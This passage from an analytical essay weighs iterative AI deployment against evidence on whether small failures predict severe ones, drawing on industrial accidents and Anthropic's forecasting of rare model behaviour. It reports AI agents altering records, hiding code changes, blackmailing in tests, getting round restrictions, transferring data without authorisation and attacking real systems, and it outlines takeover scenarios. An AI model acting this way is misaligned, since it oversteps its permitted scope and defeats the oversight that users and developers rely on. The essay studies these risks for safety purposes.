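| Short-term correlation | Many AI systems seek power at about the same time without coordinating, and together they disempower people |
| Long-term correlation | The same happens over a longer period |

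If no AI system ever gains such an advantage, there is no critical try to get right. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single system will ever be able to take over alone, and that this is worth working towards. He considers the other types harder to avoid if companies use superhuman AI agents throughout the economy. Faults that every copy shares are especially relevant to the two correlated types, which require the systems to go wrong in the same way but not to communicate.

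Reaching a critical point would not necessarily lead to disaster, since the systems might be safe. Developers would also have spent years trying to make weaker systems safe, but they would be relying on that experience to apply under conditions they had never been able to test.

Most failures are far less severe than this, and for them the third premise holds in the sense that society survives them. It did not hold for the patients who died after radiation overdoses from the Therac-25. A developer that releases a product to learn from its failures is deciding that other people will bear some of the harm. Some of those people, such as the relatives of a murder victim, are not customers and have not agreed to this.

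### Whether the lessons carry over

Evidence supports the fourth premise. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that developers can measure a concrete failure, such as an agent altering records or hiding a change to code, and build safeguards against it. It reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. Newer models' better results on the simulated break-in also support the premise, and Anthropic attributes part of that improvement to changes in training.

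However, the company could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, though it knows roughly which kinds of training reduce it. That is enough to justify more of the same training, but knowing the mechanism would give better grounds for predicting how a much stronger model will behave. Progress on tests is also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested.

A lesson can fail to transfer even within one model. In the graphical interface case, according to The Decoder, the model had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but did not fully apply this when using software. Learning from each accident works in aviation partly because airliner designs change slowly. The same approach failed with the Atlas missile, which was new and more complex. AI models gain new abilities every few months, so their developers are probably closer to the missile engineers'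 position, although AI developers can run far more tests.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that the alternatives are no safer. If a company released nothing for three years, its next public model would be much stronger than anything its customers had used, and they could face several years' worth of unfamiliar failures at once. Critics can answer that developers don't always need the public to learn about failures. Anthropic, for example, found the false tip and the four break-ins in its own test records. A developer could therefore release in steps where failures would be limited and visible, but require evidence from controlled tests before giving a model access to anything where one mistake would be irreversible.

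### Whether small failures predict large ones

Iterative deployment would be much easier to defend if frequent small failures gave a reliable measure of the risk of rare severe ones. Safety managers have long hoped for such a measure. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the insurance investigator H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle, and many companies concluded that reducing the small accidents at the base would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

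The safety engineer Fred Manuele points out that Heinrich's records no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. Heinrich was also writing about accidents of the same kind, which people who cite the triangle often forget. Cleaning an oily floor prevents both the slips that bruise workers and the slips that break their skulls, but it doesn't prevent gas explosions.

Later evidence is mixed. Yorio and Moore (2018) examined more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years and found that less severe injuries at a site helped predict later deaths there. In aviation, Barnett and Wang (2000) found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. One plausible reason is that careful airlines report more of their incidents. If so, a company that tried to reduce its number of reports could become more dangerous.

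The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows what can happen when managers watch the wrong small failures. During a start-up, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into the open air through a vent stack, formed a cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had treated its improving personal injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. That rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower is overfilled.

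BP had better warnings available. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable vapour eight times since 1994, and that operators had often filled the tower above the range of its level gauge during earlier start-ups. These were small failures of the same kind as the disaster. If BP had counted them separately, it would have had a good reason to replace the vent stack with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour.

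An AI developer's total number of thumbs-down ratings, like BP's injury rate, can fall without serious failures becoming less likely. A chatbot can become more polite and make fewer arithmetic mistakes without becoming any less likely to attack a computer system. Even figures on rule-breaking can make a model look safer than it is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, which got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and made unauthorised transfers of data in fewer than 0.0002%. In 10 million responses, these rates would still allow up to 1,000 and 20 cases respectively. They also describe the model's usual work, whereas the later Mythos 5 attacked real systems in an unusual situation.

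Small failures are most useful when they share a mechanism with a feared large one. Anthropic says that most of the actions it disclosed in October 2026 were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It similarly described the recklessness in the break-ins as a tendency to keep trying even when this could cause harm. A programming agent that gets around a minor permission restriction to finish a customer's task may therefore be a better warning than many complaints about its tone. The customer may well be pleased that the task got done, so the developer will have to look for such cases in its logs.

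### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Anthropic researchers have tried to calculate the risk of rare behaviour directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the fact that a model that refuses a dangerous request almost always has some small chance of complying. The researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

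They do this for each query in a sample and convert each probability *p* into a score:

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *s* falls roughly in a straight line as *s* increases. In a sample of 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 reaches the top score. Extending the line to one in a million forecasts the score of the most dangerous query among a million.

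For example, suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and that −ln *p* for the worst query halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast would be:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
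| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 18% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper limit on the average failure rate, but it would not show that some customer's query was likely to have an 18% chance of a dangerous answer. The forecast shows this because it uses how close each query came to failing, much like counting BP's overfilled towers instead of waiting for an explosion.

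The researchers tested forecasts for dangerous chemical instructions and power-seeking actions, among other behaviours, and found that the method could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. The forecasts about misuse were mostly right to within a factor of ten. A developer can use them to judge whether to expect a problem in the first week or the first decade, but not to show that one model is 30% safer than another. The researchers checked the forecasts against larger sets of test queries, not against real customers' conversations. OpenAI later made a comparison with real use, but it tested a different method, which replays earlier conversations.

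Behavior on long tasks is harder to forecast. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so repeating such tasks thousands of times would be expensive, and engineers can't easily calculate the probability of a long chain of actions. The sample also has to include the kind of situation being forecast. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Extrapolating from its existing exercises could have predicted the model's behavior in a million similar ones, but not in an exercise with those two features.
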